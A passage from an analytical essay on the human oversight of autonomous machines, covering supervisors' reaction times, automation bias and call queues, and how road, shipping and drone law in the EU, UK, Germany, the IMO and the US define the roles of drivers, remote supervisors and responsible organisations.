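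Most drivers respond quickly but a few take much longer, so a manufacturer that designs for the average leaves the slowest drivers without enough time. Response time also depends on the situation. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, presumably because heavy traffic gave them more to take in.

The first movement of the wheel is only the start of a safe manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues compared recommended warning times with measured takeover times and found that drivers needed about six more seconds on average, or nearly nine in total. Experiments often allow seven seconds, which some researchers consider too short. But a very early request is also risky, because drivers may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

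A remote supervisor starts with less information than a driver, who can feel the car move and look out of the window. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, describes how operators must combine separate camera feeds, maps and instrument readings. They may also have to mentally rotate the picture to work out which way a drone is facing. Remote supervisors therefore probably take longer than drivers to take over, at least if they were doing something else when the alert arrived.

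### Accepting the machine's answer

A supervisor who responds promptly may still trust the machine too much. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 World Economic Forum opinion article, describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems that the automation had also missed, or followed faulty prompts without checking them. Error rates were around 55 per cent even when the pilots had the information they needed to catch the mistake. The article gives no sample sizes, and the figure applies only to cases where the automation was wrong, which are rare in normal flight.

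This tendency, automation bias, is hard to remove because it is partly reasonable. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that when a system works reliably, it makes sense for people to attend to other things. If nothing bad happens for a while, they may become careless. A more reliable loader could therefore make its supervisor less attentive. The supervisor may also lose skill, because the loader now does the work that used to give them practice.

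Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may treat Article 14's requirement on awareness of automation bias as a duty to issue a notice. They argue that the law should require measures that reduce the bias. They point out that the organisation using the system controls many of the causes, such as tiredness, workload and poor training.

For machinery this mismatch could be worse, since the Commission's new rules need not reflect Article 26. The manufacturer might have to display an on-screen warning about over-reliance, while the quarry company would decide whether the supervisor had time to sleep and would have no matching duty under the AI rules.

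Measures against automation bias can also make supervisors too distrustful. A supervisor who doubts every reading might stop the loader dozens of times a shift. This would usually be safer than stopping it too rarely, but the company would probably tell the supervisor to stop the machine less often.

### Illustration 1: stopping distance

Suppose the loader is travelling at 20 kilometres per hour, or 5.56 metres per second, when it sends an alert about a person ahead. The distance it covers before it stops is

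v(L + t) + v²/2a

where v is its speed, L is the total link delay, t is the reaction time and a is the braking rate. The first part is the distance covered before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance.

With a link delay of 0.5 seconds, a reaction time of 5 seconds and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the loader travels about 31 metres before braking and 5 metres while braking, or about 36 metres in all. If an onboard system reacts in 0.3 seconds and needs no remote link, the loader stops in about 7 metres.

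These inputs are assumptions, not measurements of a particular loader. The five seconds cover everything from noticing the alert to pressing the button, which seems plausible for a supervisor at a desk but optimistic for a shift manager driving a van. Even with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, the loader would need about 23 metres.

A faster network would save less than 3 metres, even if it removed the link delay entirely, because most of the stopping distance comes from the supervisor's reaction time. Slowing the loader down would help more. At 10 kilometres per hour, the supervisor could stop it in about 17 metres and the onboard system in about 2.

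Only the onboard system can prevent a collision with somebody who steps out 15 metres ahead, however good the supervisor is. If a camera shows a fallen rock 200 metres away, the supervisor has more than half a minute to look at it and decide what to do. A rule that requires only that a human be able to stop the machine treats both cases the same way.

A collision in California shows how a driverless car and a remote assistant can divide the work. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes a driverless car travelling at 17 miles per hour when a nine-year-old ran out between stopped vehicles. The car braked by itself but hit the child, who reported minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

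At that speed, the car would have travelled about 42 metres during the delay and reaction time in the illustration. The assistant could not have prevented the collision, but the tasks afterwards did not require a reaction within a second or two.

### Several calls at once

One supervisor may be responsible for many machines, and two of them may need help at the same time. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested this situation with 23 people who had no experience of remote control. In a simulation, one to four driverless cars reached roadworks together and requested help. Participants had two minutes to guide them all through by drawing a path with the mouse, placing points along it or choosing from paths the system suggested. Each participant handled 30 requests in 12 trials.

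With more simultaneous requests, participants missed more of them and left stopped cars waiting longer. Their average workload score, on a 20-point scale, rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four. Choosing a suggested path was the least demanding method, averaging 6.1, compared with 9.7 for drawing one. This gives some support to the Machinery Regulation's short list of commands, which does not include drawing a route.

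Trained staff might do better than these participants, who were 28 or younger. But the simulation had no link delay, and the cars avoided collisions on their own, so a neglected car caused a traffic jam rather than a crash. Participants also knew that requests were coming, unlike a supervisor at the end of a quiet night shift.

Colley and colleagues also describe an earlier project in which 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and helped with five events. The participants wanted a view all around the truck and were unsure when it could start driving itself again. A supervisor with the same doubt might stay with one truck longer than necessary while another waited.

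### Illustration 2: waiting for the supervisor

Suppose that, on average, each loader calls the supervisor twice an hour and a call lasts one minute. The supervisor answers calls one at a time, in the order they arrive. The simplest queueing model assumes that calls arrive at random and vary randomly in length. In this model, if the supervisor spends a fraction ρ of the time on calls, the average wait for an answer is ρ/(1 − ρ) minutes.

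| Loaders | Share of time spent on calls | Average wait | Calls that wait over five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One third | 30 seconds | 1% |
| 20 | Two thirds | 2 minutes | 13% |
| 25 | Five sixths | 5 minutes | 36% |
| 30 | All of it | The queue keeps growing | Eventually almost all |

Doubling the loaders from 10 to 20 quadruples the average wait. With 20 loaders, the supervisor is still free for a third of the shift, so a manager who looked only at how busy the supervisor was might conclude there was room for more machines.

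Researchers who study drone fleets use a measure called "fan-out" to estimate how many drones one person can control. According to *FleetScape*, it depends on how long a drone stays active and how long each interaction takes. A simple version divides active time by interaction time. A loader that needs one minute of attention every half-hour would have a fan-out of about 30. At that number, the queue of loaders waiting for attention becomes unmanageable, so fan-out is better treated as an upper limit than as a staffing target.

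If two supervisors each have their own ten loaders, the average wait is 30 seconds. Sharing calls from all 20 cuts it to about 8 seconds, because when one supervisor is on a long call, the other can take the next one.

Real calls often come in clusters, which the model does not include. If a dust cloud stopped ten loaders at once, the last would wait nine minutes on average. The robotaxi company Waymo had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with failed lights that day, but sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe. The spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers contributed to congestion. Waymo temporarily suspended its service in the area and began changing the software so that cars would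 cross such junctions more decisively.

Stopped machines can also block one another. According to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, some robotaxis in the outage blocked others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. If so, answering calls in the order they arrived would not have cleared the street.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, about one for every 43. The assistants answer requests and do not monitor vehicles continuously. If the whole fleet were on the road, they could give each vehicle at most 1.4 minutes of attention an hour, less than the two minutes in the illustration. Waymo's cars must therefore need less help on average than the imaginary loaders.

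Nobody outside the seven companies can calculate the actual waits, because all of them refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey's office how often their vehicles needed help. An EU authority that wanted to judge whether one supervisor could manage 20 loaders would need to know how often the loaders need help, how long the calls last and how often they cluster.

### What makes an overseer effective

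Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. On their account, an overseer is effective only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power.** They can change what the system does or what effects it has. A supervisor with a broken stop button lacks this, and so does one whose command arrives after the collision.
- **Epistemic access.** They know enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a response. A camera that can't show the edge of the ramp may deprive the supervisor of this.
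- **Self-control.** They can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, and Sterz and colleagues also give the example of overseeing a fleet so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** They want to reduce the risk. A supervisor who earns a bonus for every tonne of rock may be reluctant to stop a loader.

Time affects the first two conditions most directly. A few seconds may not be enough to understand an alert or, in extreme cases, even to press the button.

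Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together also make a person morally responsible. If so, a supervisor who had no time to act was neither effective nor morally responsible for failing to prevent the accident, although a court might still blame them.

The account does not specify how much causal power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues accept this, because the answer depends on context and effectiveness is a matter of degree. For a moving machine, stopping distance can provide part of the answer. If a supervisor needs 36 metres to stop the loader and the camera shows only 20 metres of track, the supervisor lacks the causal power to stop it before it reaches something that appears there.

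### Why compliance is hard to test

A law that requires effective oversight needs a way to check whether a product or workplace provides it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect errors and intervene correctly.

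A checklist costs little, but a company could satisfy every item even if its supervisor never looks at the screen. An experiment provides better evidence, but it needs specialists, and its results may not apply to another site or machine. Nobody has settled how often a company should repeat the experiment, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, perhaps by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer.

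People also disagree about what makes a hiring decision fair, so it is hard to score an overseer who is supposed to catch unfair ones. It is also hard to measure a state of mind, such as whether someone "remains aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single bad decision does not prove that bias caused it.

The first problem is smaller for machines. A tester can put a dummy in the loader's path, and few people would dispute that the loader should stop. The tester can also time each step, from the alert on the screen to the wheels coming to rest, and check whether the total is short enough for the distance available.

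The rarity of emergencies is harder to reproduce in a test. If real emergencies happen once a month, a supervisor who faces ten in an afternoon of testing will be far more alert than usual. Ficarella and colleagues found slower reactions after gaps of little more than a minute, so supervisors would probably react faster in a busy test than in normal work. It would be better to insert occasional unannounced test alerts into normal shifts over several weeks. The company would lose some production, and it would have to ensure that a test could not distract the supervisor from a real alarm.

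A manufacturer also can't run this test on the customer's staff before selling the machine. It can show that trained people in a realistic control room respond within a certain time, but the result may not hold if the quarry company gives its supervisor twice as many loaders. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. For machinery, a standard could at least require the manufacturer to state the response time and number of machines it tested.

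### The charge that oversight is symbolic

In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Schwemer and Koivisto question whether the human involvement that EU technology law requires is meaningful or merely symbolic. They argue that Article 14's list of abilities presumes "almost superhuman capacities". If people lack these capacities, oversight becomes a formality that makes automation look safer than it is.

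Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, similarly criticise companies and commentators who use the phrase "human in the loop" as reassurance, without evidence that the human improves anything. They cite Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI working together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone.

The same analysis found that adding a person made the results worse when the AI outperformed people, but otherwise the combination did better than either alone. Most of this research concerns decisions and written or creative work, so it does not transfer directly to a quarry, but the pattern suggests giving people the tasks they do better than the machine.

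Wilson and colleagues also treat robots differently from software that recommends decisions. A robot has a control loop that carries information from its sensors and commands to its motors, and engineers can include a person in that loop. A clerk who approves every recommendation may be only a symbolic supervisor, but the loader's supervisor has a real connection to the machine. That connection is useful only if commands arrive in time, and the critics are right that they would arrive too late to protect a person 15 metres ahead of the loader.

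The Machinery Regulation does not allow an autonomous machine to depend on its supervisor for essential safety functions, which limits the harm a slow response can cause. The supervisor can then concentrate on slower tasks, such as refusing to start a job in bad conditions or recovering a stopped machine. The machine is standing still during these tasks, so the supervisor can usually take a minute to check another camera, phone someone on site or ask a colleague.

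This is a good reply to the critics, but people can also make mistakes on slow tasks. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a driverless Waymo car in Texas that correctly stopped for a school bus, then sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant answered "No", although red lights were flashing and the stop signs were out, and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt, and investigators have not yet determined the cause.

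The person's advice made the outcome worse, even though the car was stationary when it requested help. The companies told Senator Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it. The loader's safety functions must keep working whatever the supervisor orders, but they protect workers only where the sensors can detect them. Elsewhere, a company could require a second person to confirm that the area is clear.

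A supervisor can take time over a task only if the machine can wait safely. A loader can stand on level ground for ten minutes, but it may need to move at once if it has stopped below an unstable rock face. In the San Francisco outage, cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic that emergency crews had to get through. Manufacturers can give the supervisor more time by choosing better places for the machine to stop.

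Refusing a mission is probably the task best suited to a supervisor. After a blast, the loader is parked and someone can inspect the new rock face on foot. A mistaken refusal loses the company some production but injures nobody. The supervisor needs the company's permission to keep the loader parked until the inspection is finished, which may take half an hour.

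## Changing what the individual overseer does

If a supervisor cannot do the job in the time available, lawmakers can change the job and keep the supervisor. Road and shipping law already contain roles in which a named person stays responsible for a machine but does less of the work than a driver or captain once did.

### A driver who watches constantly

Governments agree on many technical rules for vehicles in WP.29, a forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers assistance systems that steer, brake and accelerate but do not replace the driver. The driver must watch both the road and the system, and remains responsible throughout. Braking or turning the wheel overrides the system, and overriding it with the wheel must take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

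The system also has to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. If the driver looks away from the road at more than 10 kilometres per hour, the latest permitted response is:

- after 5 seconds, a request to look back at the road
- after 8 seconds, a stronger warning with sound or vibration
- after 13 seconds, an instruction to take control immediately
- after 18 seconds, the start of a manoeuvre to stop the car safely.

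Manufacturers may act sooner. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers 650 metres in 18 seconds.

The regulation's introduction states that these systems can detect physical signs of inattention but can't directly detect mental distraction. They therefore treat a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else as attentive. The introduction also warns that drivers may rely too much on a system that works well.

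Amendments have since reduced what the driver does. The original 2024 version had detailed rules only for manoeuvres that the driver commands or confirms, such as a lane change. In June 2026 a WP.29 committee adopted further amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). ETSC, a European road safety organisation, explains in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the new rules let a car overtake, for example, without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may have their hands off the wheel when this happens on a motorway, but must keep them on elsewhere.

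In Baum and Laux's terms, a driver who must confirm an overtaking manoeuvre is a gate, and one who can only cancel it is a switch. They point out that a well-known scale of automation treats the change from approval to veto as another step, even though it gives the person a different kind of causal role. Under Regulation 171, the driver's responsibility is the same in both cases.

The original version already provided that, where possible, the driver should have at least three seconds' notice of a manoeuvre the car starts itself. Futurium's *Who Is in Control?*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, asks whether a fixed three seconds is enough for elderly or distracted drivers. It looks short, because drivers in takeover experiments took almost that long on average just to begin steering or braking. The notice therefore works only for someone who is already paying attention.

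A session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records Norway's concern that the hands-off driving and car-initiated manoeuvres in the amendments could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China and Norway also asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. This explains the purpose of the amendments but is not evidence that the earlier versions were safe.

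The June amendments are not yet in force. WP.29's decisions take effect unless enough countries object within six months of being notified, and the EU then publishes them in its Official Journal (European Commission, 2025). The amendments could therefore enter into force around the turn of the year at the earliest.

### A driver who takes over on request

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the system drives the vehicle. It applies on roads that have a physical barrier between opposing lanes of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version allowed up to 60 kilometres per hour, and the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130.

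While the system is active, it must handle every situation, including its own failures. The driver can override it at any time but does not have to spot hazards for it. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand". This can be for a planned event, such as a motorway exit, or an unplanned one, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. Any on-board display that the driver is using for something else must switch off at that moment.

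If the driver does not take over during this transition phase, the car must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which can end with the car stopped in its lane or on the hard shoulder. If a collision is imminent, the system itself must brake or swerve. The driver's role is therefore to respond to requests to take over, and the system does not rely on the driver to prevent an imminent collision.

This division of work fits the evidence on reaction times. Liang and colleagues found that drivers need nearly nine seconds to take over safely, and a car at 130 kilometres per hour travels about 325 metres in that time. The car must drive itself safely over that distance while the driver gets ready, or stop if it can't.

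Regulation 157 leaves drivers' conduct to national law, so it does not settle what the driver is responsible for. In Haufe's text of the German Road Traffic Act, a person who activates a highly automated driving function and uses it to control the car is still the driver, even when not steering. Regulation 157 does require the car to store data on interactions between the system and the driver, so an investigator should be able to find out whether a takeover request came before a crash.

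The regulation is still changing, but not in ways that affect this role. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists an industry proposal from July 2026 about how approval authorities in different countries consult one another. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that WP.29 has also adopted separate rules for fully autonomous driving systems.

### A supervisor who approves manoeuvres

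German law goes further and removes the driver. For vehicles with an "autonomous driving function", which may run only in approved areas, the Road Traffic Act creates the role of *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervision. The text published by the federal justice ministry defines the technical supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve driving manoeuvres for it. The definition was unchanged in September 2026.

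According to *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, a paper on the planned law by the law firm Rödl & Partner, the vehicle plans and carries out all its own movements, and the supervisor authorises the plan but does not steer. A separate German ordinance covers people who steer a vehicle remotely and treats them as its drivers.

Suppose a driverless shuttle stops behind a parked delivery van and proposes to pass it by crossing a solid line. The supervisor looks at the camera images and approves. The shuttle waits for a gap in the traffic and steers round the van. If the supervisor refuses, the shuttle stays where it is.

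The supervisor acts as a gate when the shuttle needs approval to pass the van, and as a switch for the rest of the journey, able to deactivate the shuttle. Neither role requires watching the road all the time, and the definition sets no response time. The shuttle is already standing still while it waits for approval, and a slow answer delays the passengers and perhaps the traffic behind them.

This is close to the supervisor's role in the Machinery Regulation. The main difference is that the German supervisor may also authorise a detour. A blocked vehicle therefore need not wait for someone to arrive on site, but the supervisor has more chances to make a mistake, as Waymo's remote assistant did about the school bus in Texas.

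A German ordinance, reproduced by the traffic law site Verkehrslexikon, sets duties for the manufacturer and the vehicle's keeper as well as the technical supervisor. A sensible division of responsibility would make the supervisor answerable for approving an unsafe manoeuvre if the pictures showed the danger, and the manufacturer answerable if they did not.

### A ship's master who may be ashore

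Under the new code for autonomous cargo ships from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, a human master should still be responsible for the ship at all times and have the means to intervene, but will no longer always have to be on the ship (*Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, 2026). The master may work from a remote operations centre unless there are people on board, in which case the master should be there too.

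The master approves the voyage plan before the navigation system uses it, and also approves any changes to the plan. During the voyage, the master should receive the ship's alerts and have access to the alert system at all times. The navigation system should have a simple, immediate override that is independent of the system it controls.

The code calls for "ample time" for a crew member or remote operator to understand the situation before taking control. This is more realistic at sea than on a road. Two ships that are six nautical miles apart and heading straight for each other, each at 12 knots, will meet in 15 minutes.

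The code still requires continuous attention through an effective watch, but the master need not keep that watch personally, and remote operators may keep it from ashore. Similarly, on conventional ships another officer keeps watch while the master sleeps. The ship must also have predefined "fallback states", which it enters when it can no longer stay within its approved limits. Depending on the risks, more than one fallback state should be available at any time.

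Responsibility can pass between people during a voyage, but only one master may hold it at a time. Whoever takes over should first have enough time to become familiar with the ship and its situation. Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, stresses that the code covers this operational responsibility and leaves civil and criminal liability to other law.

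The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not binding. According to Neves da Luz, IMO plans to begin work on a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. A framework for gathering experience with the current code is due to be discussed this month.

### One pilot, several drones

EU drone law has no separate role for a person in charge of several drones. Where a national authority allows such flights, that person is the remote pilot of each drone and must be able to change its course "at any time".

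The phrase "at any time" is unclear for a pilot with six drones. It could mean that the pilot must be able to select and redirect any one of the six, or, more strictly, that the pilot must still be able to intervene in the other five while redirecting one. The stricter reading seems better because two flights can become dangerous at the same time. But it would rule out most fleets unless somebody else could take over the other drones.

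IMO's code offers a partial model. A remote centre that runs several ships needs a separate minimum-staffing document for each ship and a combined watchkeeping plan. Every national authority that issued one of these documents must approve the plan. Screens that show alerts for several ships should sort them by ship and let an operator pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the authority may need to review the approval.

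An aviation authority could ask for the same things. A drone company would have to show who takes the second alert when two arrive together, and apply again before moving from six drones to ten. The code does not give a safe number of ships per person, and such a number would be of little use for drones, since a drone's battery may run out while it waits.

### What replaces continuous attention

| Role | What the person sees | What they may command | How fast they must act | What they answer for | What the machine must do alone |
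|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, Regulation 171 | The road and the system's warnings | All the car's movements | At once | Control of the car at all times | Stop safely if the driver ignores the warnings |
| Driver, Regulation 157 | A request to take over | All the car's movements, by overriding the system | During the transition phase | Left to national law | Drive, avoid collisions, and stop safely if nobody takes over |
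| German technical supervisor | Information from the vehicle and the manoeuvre it proposes | Approval of manoeuvres, and deactivation | No time in the definition | Their own duties, alongside those of the manufacturer and keeper | Drive, and reach a minimal-risk state |
| Ship's master | Alerts, the voyage plan and the ship's data | The voyage plan, and an override | With "ample time" to take control, though the override acts at once | Safe operation at all times | Enter a fallback state when it leaves its limits |
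| Pilot of several drones | Several maps and camera feeds | The course of every drone | At any time | The safety of each flight | Whatever the authorisation requires |

Regulation 157 and the German Act let the person stop watching because the vehicle can reach a safe state without help. Regulation 171 also provides for a safe stop, but only as a backup for a driver who should have been watching. IMO's code combines a fallback state with a human watch.

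The pilot of several drones is an unusual case. Nobody can watch six camera feeds closely at once, so in practice the pilot can't give each drone continuous attention, but the definition of a remote pilot does not require the drones to operate without it. An authority that did not add this requirement would allow one pilot to fly several drones that each need continuous attention.

### Does a thinner role keep its substance?

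The main objection to all these roles is that they make people overseers in name only. Lemos Campos argues in *The illusion of human supervision* that people who supervise automated vehicles are "set up to fail", because the law relies on them to step in after automation has weakened their attention and skill.

Her legal argument is too broad. She takes "effectively overseen" in Article 14 of the AI Act to mean constantly supervised, but the oversight the article requires depends on the system's risks and context, and the article does not apply directly to road vehicles. Her psychological argument is stronger, especially against Regulation 171. Each amendment to that regulation has given the driver less to do without changing the duty to watch or the responsibility for the result.

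Neves da Luz describes the danger as a "capability gap", in which someone has responsibility for a ship without the information, time, authority or controls to exercise it. This gap could arise with the master's duty under international law to go to the aid of people in distress where this is reasonable. A master ashore can order the ship to turn round, but can't lift anyone out of the water unless the ship carries rescue equipment that works without a crew. The IMO's code calls for such equipment.

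The best reply to the objection is that a person can do a narrow task well if they are responsible only for that task. The German supervisor has a definite question to consider, a vehicle that can wait, and the power to refuse. Colley and colleagues measured low workload when people chose from suggested paths, which suggests that they would have more attention left for checking, though it doesn't prove that they chose correctly.

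The supervisor's reply depends partly on what they see. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own judgement alongside a machine from people whose judgement depends on the machine's representation of its surroundings. If the shuttle's screen shows only the objects its software has recognised, it will not show a cyclist the software missed. The supervisor would then approve the manoeuvre in good faith without making it any safer. Unprocessed video would give the supervisor a better chance of noticing the cyclist.

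Narrowing a role can also drop duties that nobody wrote down. A bus driver notices a collapsed passenger or smoke from a nearby building, but a technical supervisor who looks at the shuttle only when it sends a request may miss both. Lawmakers who narrow a role therefore need to review every task the old role-holder did, including those unrelated to steering, and assign each to someone or something else.

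On balance, the objection succeeds against Regulation 171 as amended, and against any arrangement in which one pilot is fully responsible for more drones than they can handle. It is weaker against Regulation 157, provided that national law does not hold drivers responsible for crashes that occur before they could have taken over. It is weakest against the German supervisor. Whether it succeeds for the ship's master depends on how each ship is equipped. Neves da Luz sensibly suggests studying near misses and failed interventions to find out, since a count of uneventful voyages would reveal little about whether the master could have acted.

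### A drone inspecting power lines

Suppose a grid company sends a drone along 15 kilometres of overhead line to photograph the insulators. It flies automatically, out of the pilot's sight. Halfway along, a construction crane blocks the route.

**Constant watching.** A drone rule modelled on Regulation 171 would require the pilot to watch the whole flight, with a camera checking that the pilot was looking at the screen. The pilot would see the crane and redirect the drone. No legal definition would have to change, because the pilot already qualifies as a remote pilot. The camera would be a new design requirement or a condition of the authorisation.

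Under **takeover on request**, the drone would detect the crane, stop in the air and alert the pilot, who might have been reading reports. This would require changing the definition of "remote pilot" in Regulation 2019/945, since a person reading reports is not monitoring the drone's course. The new definition could refer to someone who remains available to take control when the drone alerts them.

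**Approval of manoeuvres.** The drone would propose a detour, and a supervisor would accept it or order the drone to land. The supervisor would not monitor the course, so the flight would probably fall into the existing gap between the definitions of "remote pilot" and "autonomous operation". Lawmakers would have to define a new role and specify which of the pilot's duties belong to it.

A **commander**, a senior employee, would approve the route and be responsible for the flight while colleagues took turns watching the drone. The current definition of a remote pilot ties responsibility for the flight to operating the controls or monitoring the course. It would have to change so that the commander could be responsible without doing either.

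One pilot would watch this drone and five others on different lines. The definition could stay unchanged if authorities read "at any time" generously. If they read it strictly, lawmakers would have to amend the definition to allow a short wait for each drone that can hold its position safely.

Approval of manoeuvres seems to suit this job best, since the crane will stay where it is and a drone with enough battery can hover for a minute or two while someone looks at the pictures. The German power to deactivate the vehicle would need adapting, because a drone whose motors stop will fall, possibly onto the line. The equivalent command should be to fly clear of the line and land.

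A helicopter would be different, because the drone would have to descend out of its way without asking anyone, whether the law made the overseer a pilot or a supervisor. If the helicopter approached head-on at 50 metres per second while the drone flew at 10, and the drone detected it 1.5 kilometres away, they would meet in 25 seconds. A pilot who had just looked away could use up 18 of those seconds before a system built to Regulation 171's timetable had to act without them, leaving seven. A supervisor might spend as long studying a proposed detour.

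## Moving the duty from a person to an organisation or a designer

Changing the overseer's job description does not give them more time to react when a helicopter is seconds away. Lawmakers could instead move responsibility for what the machine does from moment to moment from an individual to the company that runs the machine or the company that designed it. The United Kingdom and the United States have both drawn up schemes of this kind, though neither is fully in force.

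### Where the Law Commission draws the line

The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) sets out the most detailed plan for moving a pilot's duties to an organisation. The Law Commission is an independent body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales. The drone rules it reviewed are very similar to the EU's.

The Law Commission recommends keeping the current definition of a remote pilot, which depends on the ability to intervene. Some of those consulted had imagined a new "flight supervisor", who would oversee several aircraft and rarely override them. The Commission replied that this supervisor would already be a remote pilot, because they could intervene "even if only by exception". It also thought it too early to define a new role.

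This line is clear, but it is all or nothing. The Law Commission wants remote pilots to take on the duties of a "pilot-in-command" wherever the rules for crewed aircraft apply to drones. An employee who overrides one flight a month could therefore have duties much like an airline captain's. Most of those duties would pass to the company if it removed the override. Responsibility would then depend on whether the employee has an override, even if it is rarely useful.

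The Law Commission also considered flights that switch between the two modes. The current rules do not cover these flights, and the Commission recommends that any law allowing them specify who is responsible before, during and after the switch. Without such a rule, a drone could transfer control to a person just before a collision, making that person the pilot.

### What passes to the operating organisation

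For an autonomous flight, the UK and EU rules tell the operating organisation to allocate the pilot's tasks, a provision that Nawaz considers paradoxical. The Law Commission also finds it difficult to see whom the organisation could allocate them to. It would replace the provision with a duty to use a drone that can:

- comply with the limits and conditions of its authorisation
- avoid crewed aircraft, and discontinue a flight that may endanger others
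- comply with the limits of geographical zones
- follow the organisation's procedures
- stay away from emergency responses unless it has permission.

An aviation authority could test a drone against this list, which is better than asking who holds each task. But the list changes a duty about how to fly into one about which equipment to buy. If a drone that can normally avoid helicopters fails to avoid one, the organisation could argue that it chose suitable equipment and so did nothing wrong. The law would also need to make the organisation responsible for the safety of each flight. The Law Commission favours this for the highest-risk flights, but considers the future of such flights too uncertain to make a formal recommendation.

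Checks before take-off are simpler. The organisation would remain legally responsible for them, and could have an employee, ground staff or software carry them out.

The Law Commission would also make flight data recorders compulsory for autonomous drones and air taxis, to help investigators prevent further accidents. Recorders matter more when there is no pilot to describe what happened. A useful recorder on the inspection drone at the quarry's bridge would store the drone's route, what its sensors detected and the traffic data it received.

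These are recommendations, and the government has until May 2027 to give its full response. The Law Commission does not expect autonomous flight in the medium term.

### A company that answers for how a car drives

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government may authorise a car for self-driving if it can travel "safely and legally" in the intended places and circumstances. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for the way the car drives, as the law firm Shakespeare Martineau explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. If the car can travel without anyone on board who could take over, a licensed operator must oversee it too.

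A "user-in-charge" is a person who is in a position to take control of the car but is not controlling it. With some exceptions, this person does not commit an offence arising from the way the car is driven. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the regulator deals with the company. The immunity does not cover matters such as insurance.

The company faces regulatory penalties rather than prosecution for careless driving. According to Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation*, these include compliance notices, fines and suspension, and criminal liability is possible if false safety information leads to a death or serious injury. These penalties suit software better than an ordinary traffic fine, since one notice can make the company correct every car with the same fault.

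The Act grew out of earlier work by the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart, yet its approach to people who can intervene is almost the opposite of the drone proposals'. A user-in-charge is largely immune despite being able to take over, while someone who can redirect a drone has a pilot's full duties. This is partly because a remote pilot is trained and at work, whereas a user-in-charge may be an ordinary motorist reading a book, although reaction times are much the same for both.

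The government cannot authorise any cars until a statement of safety principles takes effect. In June, Lightwood announced a consultation on a draft (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The consultation closed on 9 September. CMS expects full implementation of the Act in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

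### Drone flights without a licensed pilot

The American proposal, Part 108, would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Companies now need waivers and exemptions for these flights, as the law firm DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) explains. Part 108 would instead require a permit for lower-risk work or a certificate for higher-risk work.

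The *BVLOS Fact Sheet* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes two positions at companies that hold a certificate. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, including staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the drones directly and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate.

The proposal therefore keeps a person who can intervene, and under EU law a flight coordinator who could change a drone's course would probably be a remote pilot. But it gives the company's approval more weight than the individual's licence, and it names a manager alongside the coordinator. This seems an improvement, because the manager can hire a second coordinator, which the coordinator usually can't do.

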